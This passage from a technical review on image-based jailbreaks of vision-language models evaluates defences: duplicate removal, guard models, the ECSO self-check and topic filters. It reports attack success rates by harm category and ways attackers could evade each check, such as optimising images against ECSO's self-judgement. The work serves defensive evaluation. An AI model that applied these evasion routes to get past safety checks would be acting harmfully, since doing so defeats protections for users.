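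Hao and colleagues proposed removing near-duplicates as a defence against their own attack, MLAI, which sends several versions of one optimised image. A detector compares each new image with earlier ones and discards it if it is too similar. They report that this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on MiniGPT-4 by 22.99%, but do not say whether they mean percentage points or a relative change. If the figure refers to the average over all 13 scenarios, the ASR fell from 77.75% to about 55% (percentage points) or 60% (relative change), which is still higher than the 43% they measured for the best earlier attack.

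This defence needs no information about harm categories, but it does not prevent transfer, because the one remaining image can still work on many kinds of request. It might work better against a universal image that many people reuse. A service that stored known attack images could recognise close copies whatever request came with them. An attacker could respond by optimising a new image from a different starting picture.

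Guard models are separate models that classify requests, images or answers as safe or unsafe. In *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested three input checks against their own attack, which splits a harmful request into several questions, pairs each with a scene and combines the answers. They ran the test with 50 requests on Qwen3-VL-8B, where the attack always succeeded when no defense was used.

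| Input check (October 2026) | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text of the questions | Flagged 3 questions across the 50 requests; ASR fell from 100% to 98% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Unusual wording in the text | Flagged nothing |
| ShieldGemma | Images | Blocked 148 of 398 scenes |

ShieldGemma's 37% block rate is less reassuring than it seems, because each request had about eight scenes. If blocks were independent across scenes, an average of five scenes per request would get through, and fewer than one request in 2,000 would have all eight blocked. Blocks probably cluster on certain requests, so ShieldGemma's real effect could be larger. Wu and colleagues do not report the attack success rate with the blocked scenes removed.

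They also don't break these results down by category, so it is unclear whether the guards missed some topics more than others. The larger problem seems to be that each guard checked only the text or only the image, while the harm came from the combination. In a test on four models, removing the scenes from the attack lowered its average ASR from 95% to 30.5%. A text-only filter therefore lacks much of what makes the attack work.

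### Checks on the answer

Checking the model's answer for harmful content is a natural safeguard against transfer between categories. The harm should be visible in the answer, so the check doesn't require recognising the image or knowing which category it came from.

ECSO, the defence proposed in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* in 2024, has the model answer as usual and then check whether its own answer is harmful. If the model classifies the answer as harmless, the user receives it. Otherwise, the model writes a caption of the image tailored to the request. It then answers again using only the caption and the request, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

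The self-check can work because models are often better at recognising a harmful answer than at avoiding one. In a test on 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B classified more than 95% correctly, and its accuracy was about the same with and without the images. The second answer relies on refusals the language model learned from text.

The next table converts the paper's rates of harmless answers into ASRs, for images that combine a generated scene with a written phrase.

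| Category (LLaVA-1.5-7B, 2024) | Text only | Image, no defence | Image with ECSO | Share of harmful answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.1% | 74.2% | 7.2% | 90% |
| Hate speech | 6.1% | 48.5% | 9.8% | 80% |
| Malware generation | 52.3% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 74% |
| Physical harm | 28.5% | 59.0% | 15.3% | 74% |
| Economic harm | 2.5% | 13.1% | 3.3% | 75% |
| Fraud | 14.3% | 66.9% | 14.9% | 78% |
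| Pornography | 11.9% | 30.3% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Privacy violation | 24.5% | 56.1% | 18.7% | 67% |

The average ASR over the eight categories fell from 51% to 14%. (These averages are calculated from the category rates, because the paper's average for the undefended model does not match them.) ECSO involved no training on any of the categories, so in that sense all were new to it, but its protection still depends on what the model had already learned about each kind of harm.

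Pornography is the clear exception. The ASR with ECSO was twice the text-only rate, which suggests that the self-check often missed harmful answers. But when the image contained only the written phrase, ECSO lowered the pornography ASR from 23.8% to 11.9%, the same as the text-only rate, so the weakness depends on the form of the image as well as the category.

The model gave harmful answers to more than half of the malware requests even when they were sent as plain text, so removing the image alone could not have brought the attack success rate down to 15.9%. The instruction to be harmless probably accounts for much of the improvement.

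ECSO's self-check normally includes the original image, so an attacker could try to optimise an image that makes the model give a harmful answer and then judge that answer safe. A separate guard model that receives only the answer would avoid this problem. It would still have difficulty with attacks like Wu and colleagues', which collects harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations. They tested guards only on inputs and did not score the separate answers, so their study doesn't show how many pieces an answer check would catch.

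### Filters for single categories

A developer may add a filter for one category because its harm is especially serious or easy to recognise. If the filter acts on requests or answers, that category's column in the matrix should have low values.

Chen and colleagues found a possible example in GPT-4o. Of the four attacks in their table, the two that hide the request in the image as disguised text succeeded less often on sexual content than on any other category. They suggest this may reflect an additional filter.

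| Category (GPT-4o, October 2026) | Disguised text, first version | Disguised text, second version | Twelve-tile composite | Invented context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation and deception | 92% | 92% | 42% | 35% |
| Illegal goods and services | 80% | 74% | 20% | 33% |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 76% | 82% | 22% | 29% |
| Non-violent crimes | 100% | 92% | 39% | 27% |
| Violence | 74% | 93% | 22% | 19% |
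| Sexual content | 62% | 62% | 24% | 16% |
| All requests | 81% | 83% | 28% | 26% |

Differences in base rates can't explain the pattern, since the plain requests succeeded only 1.3% of the time overall. Sampling error is a more serious concern because, with about 50 requests on sexual content, the margin of error on the 62% rate is about 13 points. The gap from the overall rate is probably real, but the 12-point gap from violence in the first column may not be. The composite images also had a slightly higher ASR on sexual content than on three other categories. A filter on the topic of the answer should have lowered that rate too, unless it missed those answers for some other reason. Even if GPT-4o has such a filter, 62% of the disguised requests on sexual content still succeeded.

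Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SceneSafetyBench, gives results by category for newer models. It has 400 image-question pairs in eight of the MM-SafetyBench categories. The images came from the web, some of them redrawn in other styles, and the researchers wrote each question to rely on its image. They tested nine models, including three commercial ones.

| Category (October 2026) | Pairs | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average of nine models |
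|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 87 | 11.5% | 55.2% | 12.6% | 60.2% |
| Hate speech | 30 | 23.3% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 58.9% |
| Malware generation | 110 | 81.8% | 94.5% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| Physical harm | 78 | 24.4% | 48.7% | 20.5% | 59.4% |
| Economic harm | 36 | 2.8% | 19.4% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| Fraud | 28 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 10.7% | 52.0% |
| Pornography | 8 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
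| Privacy violation | 23 | 26.1% | 47.8% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| All pairs | 400 | 34.5% | 58.5% | 31.0% | 64.3% |

ASRs are unusually high for malware on all three commercial models. Without the malware pairs, the overall ASRs would be 17% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 45% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A good malware filter would therefore remove most of the successes on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, but fewer than half on Gemini. The filter would have to distinguish malware from ordinary programming and security work, and the difficulty of doing so may be why the models did so poorly on malware.

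The rates are high partly because each pair had three attempts and counted as a success if any of them succeeded. The pornography column covers eight pairs, so one different verdict would change its rate by 12.5 points. Wu and colleagues do not report text-only base rates by category, so it is unclear how much of the malware rate is due to the images.

The base rates come from a sample of only 50 pairs, tested on two open models. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% for the rewritten question without an image, 40% with a picture of one relevant object, 66% with several objects and 76% with the full scene. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it was 44% without an image and between 86% and 88% with each type of picture. The test did not include a blank or unrelated image. Because the question relies on the picture, some of the difference between the results with and without an image may come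 from information missing in the text-only version, rather than from the image weakening refusal.

GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, rating harmfulness from 1 to 10, and fit to the original request and detail each from 1 to 5. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 3 on all three scales. On 50 answers from one open model, these verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 94% of the time. The researchers did not repeat this comparison for each category.

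The separate ratings show why refusals alone would be a poor measure. On illegal activity, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers averaged 4.3 out of 5 for fit and 4.2 for detail, but only 2.1 out of 10 for harmfulness. The model apparently gave detailed, relevant answers that left out the dangerous content. On malware, its answers averaged 5.7 for harmfulness. A filter that blocked every answer on a sensitive topic would also remove many harmless answers.

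These results show which categories are vulnerable to images made for them. They don't show transfer between categories, because each image was tested only with the question it was made for. If an image weakens refusal in general, it could do the most damage in these vulnerable categories, even if it was made for another one.

### Holding out whole categories

To find out whether a safeguard covers new kinds of harm, a developer can build it once with all categories and again without the one under test. The second version should have the same amount of training data, so that the missing category is the only important difference. Let $A_j$ be the ASR on category $j$ without the safeguard, $D_j$ the ASR with the full version and $D_j^{-}$ the ASR with the version built without category $j$. The share of the protection that remains is

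$$H_j = \frac{A_j - D_j^{-}}{A_j - D_j}$$

$H_j$ is the counterpart of retained gain for defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that malware requests have an ASR of 60% with no safeguard, 6% with the full safeguard and 24% with a version trained without malware. Then $H_j$ is (60 − 24)/(60 − 6) = 36/54, or about 0.67. A developer should also report the remaining ASR, because keeping two-thirds of the protection can sound adequate even though four times as many attacks succeed as with the full safeguard.

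Leaving out one category is often too easy a test. If the malware category is left out but the illegal activity category includes requests about hacking, the safeguard has still been trained on requests very similar to those about malware. A harder test leaves out the whole group of similar requests, including any in the privacy violation category about secretly recording someone's typing. The developer should form these groups in advance, based on how similar the requests themselves are.

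Comparing two versions of the safeguard can then show whether similarity matters. One leaves out malware and the requests most like it, and the other leaves out malware and the same number of unrelated requests. If the ASR on malware is clearly higher with the first version, the safeguard was relying on similar categories. If the two rates are close, it probably acts on something more general, such as the jailbreak-related shift. Removing that shift protected LLaVA-1.5-7B across all five HADES categories.

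The full transfer matrix for each version should include images from every source category, with text-only and blank-image base rates for every column. With eight categories, a full version and eight versions that each leave one out, there are 576 cells, excluding base rates. The matrix also needs harmless requests close to each category, because a safeguard that refuses these too can appear to generalise. Scene images, written phrases and optimised images need separate matrices, as the results for EVA's partial edits show.

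Confirming a low attack success rate (ASR) takes more requests than developers might expect. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true ASR is still about 6%. With eight requests, as in the pornography category of SceneSafetyBench, the limit is about 31%. A reported ASR of 0% therefore means little without the number of requests.

Attackers who know about a safeguard will also change their images, so testing it on a fixed set of old attacks isn't enough. EVA lowered the average ASR of optimised images on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 63.5% to 0% across four sets of requests. When Wang and colleagues optimised new images against the edited model, the ASR rose to 12.5%. They kept the attack's original settings, so an attacker who also adjusted them might do better. Chen and colleagues also call for testing defences against attackers who adapt.

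The tester should adapt the images to the safeguard. For a consistency check, the tester should generate scenes that match each request. For duplicate removal, they should use images from separate optimisation runs. For ECSO, they should optimise the image against both the answer and the self-check.

An adaptive attacker can also choose the source category. The average of a column then understates the risk, because the attacker will use whichever image works best on that target. If images from seven source categories each have an ASR of 5% on malware and those from the eighth have 45%, the average is 10%, but the attacker can expect 45%. To estimate the attacker's ASR fairly, the tester should choose the best source on one set of requests and measure its ASR on another, since the highest of eight noisy rates will usually be too high.
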